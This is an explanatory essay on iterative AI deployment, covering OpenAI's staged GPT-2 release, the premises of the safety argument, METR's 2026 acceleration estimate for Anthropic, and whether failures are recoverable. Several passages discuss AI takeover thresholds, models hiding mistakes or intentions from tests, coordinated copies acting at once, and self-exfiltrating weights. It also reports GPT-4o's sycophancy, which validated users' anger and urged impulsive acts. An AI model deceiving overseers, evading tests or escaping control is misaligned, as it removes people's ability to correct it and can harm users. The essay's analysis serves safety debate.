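# Iterative deployment of AI: the premises behind gradual release and the role of catastrophe estimates

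## Gradual public release as a safety policy

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing AI systems to the public in steps and using what developers learn from each release to make the next one safer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has described its own practice this way since 2022, and much of the public argument over the policy concerns that company. Ordinary software firms follow a similar routine, releasing a version, watching what goes wrong, fixing it and releasing a better one. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that releasing a system whose dangers nobody fully understands can reduce the danger from later systems.

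Gradual release can mean widening the audience for a single system, from a few testers to everyone, or it can mean releasing a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and giving each one to everyone at once. OpenAI has done both at different times, and its critics sometimes object to one while its defenders have the other in mind.

### The alternatives

The usual alternative is for the developer to keep studying a finished system in the laboratory and delay or restrict its public release. OpenAI did a mild version of this with GPT-4, which it held back for more than six months of testing and safety work, according to *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). The most advanced systems are often used inside the company before the public has access to them, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026)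 treats internal deployment as a separate stage between sandboxed research and outside release.

Under release to trusted users, only a chosen group can use the system. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises Irene Solaiman's description of release options as a gradient, which runs from fully closed systems, through staged release and access over the developer's servers, to models that anyone may download. Each option trades some control for openness. Because trusted users are few and mostly well behaved, the developer learns less from them about what a careless or malicious public would do.

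A pause in development is more drastic than holding back or trusted access because it delays more capable systems, rather than restricting who may use an existing one. A company that pauses alone leaves its rivals free to continue, so a pause that binds everyone needs governments to enforce it. Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI and later moved to its competitor Anthropic, wrote in *GPT2, Five Years On* that he had come to disagree with ideas such as a worldwide shutdown, because governments seldom give back the powers they acquire. He did allow that such ideas have redeeming qualities.

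### GPT-2 and what followed

OpenAI's practice of gradual release goes back to GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text). The company announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* but declined to post the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download and keep. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news, spam and abuse in bulk. It released a much smaller version instead, called the decision an experiment, and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

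In May OpenAI named the approach staged release. It releases a family of models over time, smallest first, and after each stage people have time to examine the model and OpenAI can look at the effects. The sizes in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* and are given in parameters, a rough measure of a model's scale.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI did alongside |
|---|---|---|
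| February | 124 million | Withheld the full model and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with partners in AI and security |
| August | 774 million | Worked with four research organisations on misuse, bias and detection |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Published its findings and a tool for detecting GPT-2's output |

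Findings from the earlier stages influenced OpenAI's later decisions. In August it reported a study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious, and that a partner's finding or a case of misuse could still change the plan. In November, its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported a survey in which the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 of the version already released. The small difference inclined the company to release the full model, and it had also seen no strong evidence of misuse.

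By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and before November other developers had released larger models. Withholding the last version could not have protected much by then, and OpenAI said it was completing the sequence to give the field a test case of a full staged release. The episode is useful evidence about how to run a staged release, but it gives little evidence of whether this one prevented any harm.

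OpenAI changed its method of release with GPT-3 in June 2020. Customers used the model through an API, an interface that sends requests to a system the company controls. This matters for safety because a company can cut off an abusive customer or withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) made the first detailed case for learning through release, after two years of this approach. The company had prepared for political influence operations and malicious code. It caught hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3, many of them for other purposes, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of the model's output because it expected propagandists to want long articles, but in a pilot study the cap had little effect on violations.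 OpenAI concluded that it had learned far more from deployment than it could have from research alone. The company was judging its own policy, and all its examples involve small harms, but they are specific and somewhat embarrassing, which makes them more credible.

OpenAI's (2022) announcement of ChatGPT that November had a section headed "Iterative deployment", which presented the product as the latest step in a series. GPT-3 had begun as a private trial, but OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public as a free research preview, so the release was gradual mainly in that it followed earlier models.

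In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* connected the policy to the company's larger aim, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. It says that releasing weaker systems is meant to avoid situations in which humanity has "one shot to get it right". A gradual transition, it argues, gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place while the stakes are still fairly low. The blogger Scott Alexander restated this argument in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, writing that preparation goes better when events move gradually and there are concrete AIs to think about. OpenAI also said it would "significantly change" its plans if the balance of benefits and harms from deployment shifted.

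### The continuous world

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) is the fullest statement of the reasoning. In it, the company says it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

The two views of AI progress lead to different safety policies. If progress is discontinuous, developers can learn little about the system after the jump from the systems before it. They can only practice for it by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". If progress is continuous, the next system will resemble the current one, so developers can make it safe by learning from how the current one works in use. Deployment then "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI gave GPT-2 as its example of the first policy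 and presented iterative deployment as the second.

OpenAI hedged its position on the page more than this contrast suggests. It wrote that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It also foresaw models whose risks would be unacceptable even when weighed against their benefits, and said it might test those in secure settings or limit them to trusted users. So the company does not treat public release as right for every system, and its 2026 proposals take that reservation further.

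### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and co-wrote the 2019 announcement and its May update. He praised most of the 2025 page but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage considered the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and said it foreshadowed that approach. OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. Brundage said that "none of it" rested on a belief in discontinuous AGI.

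The record mostly supports him. OpenAI's February 2019 announcement gave misuse as the reason and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which draws on interviews with OpenAI staff, describes staged release almost as one would define iterative deployment, as a feedback loop in which the laboratory watches how people use one version and takes that into account when sharing the next.

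OpenAI did not make the gradual plan explicit on the first day, and MIT Technology Review described the move to staged release in May as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. A senior employee told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic, a way of changing publication habits before they became very important some five years later. This sounds like rehearsal, which is how OpenAI now describes it. But the employee's stated reason was that progress was fast and getting faster, which someone can believe without expecting a jump.

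The dispute affects who bears the burden of proof. If the caution over GPT-2 came from a theory that OpenAI has since dropped, similar caution today looks outdated, and anyone who wants to wait has to prove that a danger is near. If GPT-2 was itself iterative deployment, the policy has always allowed withholding a model for nine months because of a suspicion, and it leaves open how fast and how widely to release. Brundage feared that the 2025 page set up the first reading, under which a company needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it acts and otherwise will "just keep shipping".

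GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but this does little to support OpenAI's version. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, because going step by step is meant to test whether a model is dangerous while it can still be turned off. Even a sensible precaution against an unlikely harm will look unnecessary most of the time.

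### Reasons for release that are not about safety

OpenAI's 2025 page lists several purposes for iterative deployment: understanding safety and misuse, giving society time to adapt, and putting the benefits of AI into people's hands. The last is an argument about access, and it can justify release even if release makes the world somewhat more dangerous, provided the benefits are large enough. In 2023 OpenAI had also said that wide access would decentralise power and bring more people into research. This is partly a safety argument, since concentrated power is itself a danger.

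Mowshowitz argued that ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a surge of AI spending across the industry, bring OpenAI capital and attention, and help turn the company into a product business. In his view, these effects had little to do with whether progress is continuous. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry, was harsher, telling Nolan that the 2025 page was an excuse to "dump stuff in the real world" without first testing it properly in isolation.

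A commercial motive does not refute a safety argument, and both can support the same decision. In 2022 OpenAI observed that customers overwhelmingly preferred the models it had tuned to follow users' intentions, although that work had begun as research on long-term safety. The company also conceded that commercial and safety aims would sometimes conflict, because more powerful systems often take longer to evaluate and the delay reduces profit. The reasons for release are still distinct. If a release taught nobody anything and gave society no useful practice, there would be no safety reason for it, but there would still be the commercial reason and most of the access reason.

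### The safety argument, premise by premise

Leaving aside the other reasons, the argument is as follows. OpenAI has not published it in numbered form, so the wording is a reconstruction.

1. AI advances in steps small enough for the lessons of one system to apply to the next.
2. When a released system fails, the failure is recoverable: people can still stop, repair the damage and try again.
3. Failures in public use reveal dangers that laboratory study would have missed or found later, and developers and governments act on what they learn.
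4. Exposure to weaker systems leads society to adapt its laws, defences and habits in time for stronger ones.
5. Therefore gradual release is safer than holding back.

The first premise is a continuous world, in which each AI system is a small step from the last. "Small" can refer to a system's abilities, its effects or the time between systems, and a step may be small in one of these respects but not the others. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubted this premise in particular. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from those it had deployed before.

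OpenAI assumes the second premise more than it defends it. The premise is implicit in the 2023 remark about learning while stakes are low, and in the hope of avoiding a situation with only one chance to get things right. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, questioned it when he warned that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them. That risk is tolerable when the harm is spam about medical products, but whether it stays tolerable depends on how bad the worst early failure can be.

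The experience with GPT-3 supports both halves of the third premise at a small scale. OpenAI discovered unexpected misuse and changed its detection systems in response. The fourth premise concerns everyone other than the developer. A developer can learn a great deal from a release while schools, courts and hospitals learn nothing or learn too late.

The premises also depend on one another. If the first is false, one system's failures may mislead people about its successor, however carefully they study them. If the second is false for some system, the third does not help with that system, because nobody can use the lesson.

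The four premises together do not quite establish the conclusion, because it compares release with holding back. Developers can also learn while holding systems back, and release has drawbacks that none of the premises mention. The clearest example is the surge of investment after ChatGPT. If a release brings stronger systems forward by several years, the lost preparation time may outweigh the lessons learned. OpenAI's 2023 statement lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. A complete version of the argument would need a further premise, that the lessons from release outweigh the harm from this acceleration.

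### Where the probability of catastrophe comes in

None of the premises includes an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. OpenAI gave no figure on its 2025 page either, but wrote that the failures it worries about range from harm to one person, through painful setbacks for humanity, to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". Two years earlier, it had said it would operate as if the risks were existential.

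The possibility of an irrecoverable loss is in tension with the second premise, which excludes it. The two are compatible if failures are recoverable with today's systems but stop being so at some later point. The argument then holds only up to that point, and developers need a way to tell when it is close. Mowshowitz agreed with iterative deployment for the models of early 2025 on roughly those terms, holding that the policy is good only if a developer also uses its releases to learn when to stop.

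A catastrophe estimate, which people in the field often call p(doom), is a person's stated probability that advanced AI will cause an irreversible disaster on the scale of humanity. It expresses a degree of belief, because there are no past civilisations with advanced AI from which to measure a frequency. Two people who both answer 10% may mean different things. One may count only human extinction, while the other also counts a permanent loss of human control. One may assume that companies carry on as they are, while the other averages over everything governments might do.

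A moderate estimate puts the probability of catastrophe at roughly 5% to 30%, though the harm itself would be extreme. Someone who says 10% thinks disaster probably won't happen but still sees a one in ten chance of losing everything. People with estimates in this range disagree about release, which may be because they differ on the four premises. Someone at 25% who accepts all four has a strong reason to favour gradual release, since it reduces a risk they consider large, while someone at 5% who thinks the next system's failure could be irreversible has a reason to hold that system back.

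Clark worried that parts of the AI policy community think AGI is extremely likely to destroy humanity and conclude that this justifies any action in the present. That conclusion is much harder to draw if the probability is 10%, because the downsides of delay then matter too, as does the chance that delay makes things worse.

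## What "continuous progress" has to mean

OpenAI's case for gradual release starts from the claim that AI progress is continuous. People use "continuous" for at least five different claims, and someone can easily accept one while rejecting another. The cases in this table are invented, but they resemble real events.

| Claim | A case in which it holds | What fails in the same case |
|---|---|---|
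| Progress follows past trends | AI's abilities double every three months, just as they have for years | Progress is not slow |
| Progress is slow | A laboratory builds one system every twenty years, each far better than the last | The steps are not small |
| Each system is only slightly more capable than the last | Each model hides its mistakes slightly better than the one before, until the usual tests stop catching them | The safety lessons do not carry over |
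| Safety lessons from one system hold for the next | A company's method for catching misuse of its public model works equally well on a stronger model that only its staff can use | The public does not have nearly the best system |
| The systems the public uses are close to the best that exist | A company releases every model as soon as it is ready, and a new design makes the latest one better than anyone forecast | Progress does not follow past trends |

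The safety argument for gradual release depends on the last three claims in the table. Safety lessons from one system have to apply to the next. Small steps matter because the worst thing a new system does should then be only a little worse than what people have already coped with. And the public needs to have nearly the best system, because otherwise the danger comes from a more capable system than the one people have experience with.

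The argument for gradual release does not require progress to follow past trends. If AI stalled for three years and then resumed in small steps, forecasts based on those trends would be wrong, but developers could continue learning as before.

It does not strictly need slow progress either. The reviewer Clara Collier made this point about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity will get only one attempt at making a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) safe. Collier's review, which the forum discussion *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes, holds that people will have more than one shot if progress is slow and continuous, "or even relatively fast and continuous". ("FOOM" is slang for a leap to superintelligence within days or hours.)

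The speed of progress still matters indirectly. If a company releases a model every six months, faster progress means a larger increase in capability with each release and less time to learn between one level of capability and the next. The premise that society adapts depends more directly on calendar time, since courts and schools don't work faster when models improve.

### A predictable trend can still be dangerous

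*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* criticizes OpenAI's use of the word "continuous". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, published the essay in a series that presents its authors' views, not the institute's. Forecasters call progress continuous when a new observation fits the trend they would have drawn from earlier data. Such a trend can still be steep. The author argues that if a trend leads to a dangerous outcome, being able to predict it does not make that outcome any safer.

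OpenAI may have meant "continuous" as "slow and gradual", which the author calls a common misinterpretation. But OpenAI predicts on the same page that the world after AGI will differ more from today's than today's differs from that of the 1500s. The author finds this prediction reasonable, but thinks it relies on new processes such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of producing better ones. So neither meaning fits. OpenAI seems to be promising a transition that is gradual and manageable yet transforms the entire world in a few years, which the author calls "doublespeak".

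OpenAI wrote that the transformation would start within a few years and gave no date for its end, so the essay overstates the prediction when it has OpenAI expecting centuries of change within a few years. "Slow" would still be the wrong word, because five centuries' worth of change over thirty years would be very fast.

A better defence of OpenAI is that it meant neither of the two things the essay considers. Its page describes a series of systems and a world experiencing "incrementally better capabilities", which implies that each step is small. Progress can still be fast if there are enough small steps, so the page is coherent on this reading.

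The defence depends more on lessons carrying over, and OpenAI's own statements on that are cautious. It conceded that lessons from earlier models, and from different training methods, are useful but not definitive. The same page says that the company was then adapting to a new paradigm, models that reason in writing before they answer. So OpenAI was relying on earlier lessons during the kind of change that, by its own account, makes them less reliable.

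The MIRI essay also quotes an earlier OpenAI announcement that the company's alignment techniques (its methods for making AI systems act as intended) "will not scale to superintelligence". Those techniques rely on people to supervise the AI, and people can't reliably supervise something much smarter than they are. OpenAI now looks for methods that improve as models improve, but it says that using increased intelligence to align superintelligence is "not yet proven". So OpenAI expects some of its lessons to stop applying at some point, and it doesn't know whether replacements will be ready.

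The philosopher Will MacAskill is more hopeful without expecting slow progress. In a passage that *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* reproduces, he allows that AI might go from automating AI research to superintelligence in months or years. But he thinks it is a mistake to ask whether today's humans could align a superintelligence, because they first have to align a system somewhat below AGI, then work with that system to align AGI, and so on up to superintelligence. This is probably the best version of the argument from small steps, because each step brings new helpers as well as new dangers. But it requires every helper to be trustworthy. If one conceals a flaw, the people relying on it may pass the flaw on to its successor.

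### How smooth growth can produce a sudden failure

*takes on takeoff*, another forum post, points out that inputs such as computing power or investment can change continuously and still produce a sudden jump in some result further downstream.

Suppose a task has 100 steps in a row and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. The same progress would look steady to someone tracking the error rate per step, but someone tracking finished tasks would see a system that was useless for a long time and then became useful fairly abruptly.

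In the discussion about FOOM, a commenter cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986. Cold had stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. Temperature varies smoothly, but the commenter describes the seal's job as close to binary, in that either it keeps the gas in and the rocket works, or it lets the gas out and everything explodes.

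According to a comment in an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report on the accident, temperature was the most significant factor in the seals' performance, and every test above 55°F (13°C) had sealed. An engineer who knew only those tests would have seen a perfect record but learned almost nothing about how the seals would perform on a much colder morning. The weather had to be only somewhat outside the tested range for those results to stop applying.

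However, the seals had a range of outcomes between safe and fatal. On an earlier cold launch, gas had leaked past them without destroying the shuttle, which provided evidence about the risk from low temperatures. *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, an engineer's account, reproduces the chart from the readiness review for the next flight. According to the chart, low temperature had raised the probability of such a leak, the next flight could behave the same way, and the condition was acceptable.

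For AI, the threshold that worries people most is the point at which a system could seize control if it tried. A commenter on the forum essay *Continuity Assumptions* argues that this threshold exists however gradual progress is. Suppose today's AI is only slightly better than yesterday's, but it can take an action that would kill everyone and yesterday's could not. That difference matters even though the gain in ability is small, and yesterday's good behaviour came from a system without that option. This reasoning underlies the idea of a critical try, the first use of a system powerful enough that its failure could not be undone.

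The essay is fairly optimistic about such thresholds, though it notes that "continuity does not imply safety". It distinguishes a true jump, with nothing in between, from a slope so steep that it looks like a jump from a distance. On a slope there will be in-between systems, including some that try to deceive people and are bad at it. In the essay's example, a developer tests a model for deception throughout its training. Scores on those tests would start to rise before the model became good enough at deception to be dangerous, and the developer could then slow down or stop.

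Several commenters doubted that the in-between systems would help much. One imagined a new kind of AI that went from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence within 24 hours of training. This is continuous by the essay's definition, but it is hard to see what anyone would learn along the way. The author replied that developers could still halt the training if their oversight was fast enough. Another commenter asked how developers would know when to halt it, since a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving. I think the disagreement is about whether faults would be visible in the in-between systems and whether someone would be watching at the right moment.

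The danger may also come from many systems acting together. One AI might be too weak to take control, but thousands of copies with the same aims could wait and then act at once, taking the population from harmless to unstoppable with no stage in between. The usual reply is that the arguments against sudden jumps apply to groups of systems as well as to single ones. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives a version of this reply to the worry that developers could copy the first AGI so cheaply that a vast number would appear almost overnight. It answers that any software can be copied cheaply, and that this rarely causes a jump. A new audio player, for example, only replaces a slightly worse one on each machine. In the same way, a new population of AI systems would mostly replace a slightly weaker one, which had its own chances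 to misbehave and get caught.

This reply works well for the population's capabilities but less well for its observable behavior. If AI systems learn to hide their intentions and judge their chances of success before they become able to take control, weaker populations will have no reason to make the clumsy early attempts that would give them away. The reply also depends on older systems being only slightly worse than newer ones. AI Impacts accepts that copying could amplify a jump that had already happened for another reason.

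### The evidence on step size

Technological progress has usually come in small steps. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By that measure, computer chess jumped a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and the group had verified only around five. It found no convincing reason to expect AI to be different, though it called the question open.

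One argument it rejected was that AI would speed up its own improvement. It said that feedback loops are common but very few become fast enough to dominate events. The argument would be more convincing, it said, if there were strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop. Even then, each step would be only a little faster than the last, so the result would not strictly be a jump, though it could feel like one to people living through it.

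In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, published evidence about such a loop at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), between August 12 and October 29 a team equal to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. The main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into one score.

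METR found that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. According to a passage from METR's report quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before it.

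When models from all developers were included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be weak evidence about more complicated work.

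Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Bot Mutiny lists some of the missing evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. The doubling is a credible estimate for one company on one kind of task, but being more certain of it requires trusting METR.

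If the estimate is right, progress at Anthropic is fast and has departed from its earlier trend. But an extra year's worth of progress spread over twelve months is very different from a ten-year jump, and it could still come in many small steps.

They might not stay small. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much AI must be helping researchers for progress to double. The reasoning in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes as follows:

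1. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. (If the two had contributed equally before, software would have to improve three times as fast.) Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If both matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, which gives roughly four to nine.
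3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. If better models help researchers even more, the pace will more than double, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, though this pushes a simple model a long way. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but it understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

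Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to each of four other measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures also showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of a new method, in which models reason before answering. A simple view of trends does not easily explain this kind of acceleration.

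METR's time horizon, one of those three measures, is the length of task that an AI agent can complete about half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, which is a little more than tripling each year. *METR Time Horizons* reported that it was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026 and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

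### Releases every six months, at two speeds

The time horizon can show how doubling the pace of progress affects gradual release. Going from a model that can handle one-hour tasks to one that can handle 64-hour tasks, or about eight working days, requires six doublings of the time horizon. These take 42 months at the old pace of seven months per doubling and 21 months at twice that pace.

Now suppose that a company releases a one-hour model today and a new model every six months. At the old pace, it releases six models between the two levels before one reaches 64 hours at month 42. At twice the pace, it releases only three in between, at months 6, 12 and 18. The next model, at month 24, can handle tasks of about 116 hours, so the company never releases one close to the 64-hour level.

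The table also includes two other figures from METR's assessment, 1.4 for all developers and 2.9 at the top of its range. The table is based on the assumption that the time horizon speeds up by the same factor as the benchmark index, which may not be true.

| Pace compared with the old one | Months between the two levels | Releases in between | Growth in task length per release |
|---|---|---|---|
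| 1 | 42 | 6 | 1.8 times |
| 1.4 | 30 | 4 | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 21 | 3 | 3.3 times |
| 2.9 | 14.5 | 2 | 5.6 times |

The last column is 2 raised to the number of doublings in six months, which is 6/7 at the old pace and 12/7 at twice that pace. Doubling the pace therefore squares the growth factor per release, from 1.8 to 3.3. The faster case is plausible, because twice the old pace means nearly elevenfold growth a year, close to the tenfold that *METR Time Horizons* reports.

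The company could make its steps small again by releasing every three months. It would have six models in between, each 1.8 times better than the last, as before. But the public would have only three months with each model, and the full improvement would still take 21 months. OpenAI took two years to give its first detailed account of what it had learned from GPT-3. It was learning and making changes throughout that time, but some kinds of misuse take time to appear, and more frequent releases don't make them appear sooner.

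Nobody knows how large a step can be before the safety lessons from one release stop applying to the next. A factor of 3.3 may be manageable for spam and disastrous for a harm with a threshold. The arithmetic does show that a company's steps can become much larger while it keeps the same release calendar and describes its policy in the same words.

### The models the public does not have

The example assumes that the company's best model is the one it has just released, but its staff may have been using a better one for some time. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR allowed for this by dating each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. This put released and unreleased models on the same timeline, though METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

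Including the internal models changes what the trend looks like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single step up with Mythos, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, and no change of pace otherwise. The internal models rule that story out, in his view, and raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. So the public can be behind on the direction of progress as well as on the models themselves. (The single-step story would be no comfort to a defender of gradual release anyway, since a large step is what the policy is meant to avoid.)

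Anthropic's reports show a similar lag. According to Brinsa, the company said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

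Brinsa notes that an internal model may also be helping to build its successor while the public record ends with the previous generation. If the internal model has a flaw that only wide use would reveal, the flaw could affect its successor before the public has had a chance to find it.

There are few public figures for the size of the gap, but GPT-4 was tested for six months before release, which gives a rough idea of what is possible. At the old pace, an internal model six months ahead of a company's public models could handle tasks 1.8 times as long, and at twice that pace, 3.3 times as long.

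Longer testing before release makes each release safer, but it also leaves the public learning from an older model than the one the developer's staff can use. A developer that wants to test for longer and still keep this gap small has to limit how much its staff use the new model in the meantime, including for the research that produces the next one.

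## Failures that can be recovered from

Gradual release also depends on failures being recoverable, so that people can stop, repair the damage and try again. A single failure can affect three things, and people may recover one of them without the others:

- the model, which its developer may be able to withdraw or retrain
- the people it harmed, who may or may not get back what they lost
- human control over what happens next, meaning that people can still decide what AI systems do and switch them off

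The safety argument depends mostly on people keeping control. As long as they do, they can withdraw a bad model, help its victims as far as possible and do better next time, none of which they can count on if they lose control. This is a narrow idea of recovery, because a failure that killed a thousand people would count as recoverable if people kept control, even though the deaths couldn't be undone.

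### What a developer can take back

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It ran the model on its own servers and still had the earlier version, so it could reverse the update almost completely, and human control of the model was never in doubt.

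Restoring the old model would not undo the harm to any users who had made a bad decision because of the update, such as quitting a job or cutting off a friend. Nobody knows how many did, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so one in 100,000 would be 5,000 people.

Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out soon afterwards that OpenAI could not have withdrawn the update if it had published the weights. A developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. Governments can still punish misuse, and the owners of computers can turn them off, but nobody can be sure that every copy has been stopped. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most dangerous capabilities, accordingly lists publishing an existing model's weights among the changes that can require a new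 safety assessment.

Stolen weights are harder to deal with than published ones, because the thief probably has bad intentions and the developer may not know who has the copy. The worst case is a system that copies its own weights to outside computers. Published or stolen weights do nothing until somebody runs them, whereas a system that has copied itself may hide, earn money for more computing power and make further copies. People might still find it and shut it down, but until they did, their control would be in doubt and the system would be working against their efforts to recover.

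### The case for trial and error

The idea that people should learn from failures, instead of trying to prevent all of them, is older than modern AI. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means learning from errors how to recover in better shape. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

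According to *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of the book, the reasoning is that a free and decentralised society lets a great many people make small forays into the unknown. Some forays end badly, but the danger becomes apparent before society has committed to a response, and people gradually learn to master it. A central authority that forbids the forays also prevents people from learning from them. Wildavsky held to this view after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written within days, he denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

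The argument works only if errors stay small, and Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that people need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover" if they believe their situation is so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. Wildavsky's argument supports gradual release where failures are recoverable, but it can't show that AI failures are recoverable.

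Wildavsky's forays are also small because different people make them separately, so one person's mistake hurts few others and everyone else can learn from it. When a company updates a model with hundreds of millions of users, all of them are in the same trial at once. The GPT-4o failure was fairly mild but reached a huge number of people. Offering a system to a few testers and then slowly widening the audience is closer to Wildavsky's idea than giving each new system to everybody.

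### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks AI will eventually become too powerful for trial and error. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that alignment has to work on the first critical try, when failure would kill everyone. He says people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he worries that early methods in any field tend to be bad.

Yudkowsky's example comes from neural networks, which pass each signal through a simple formula called an activation function. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, a complicated and fragile function that made networks hard to train. Its eventual replacement just turns negative numbers into zero, and it works much better. Yudkowsky expects that when people first have to align a system that could kill them, they will only have methods as complicated and fragile as the sigmoid.

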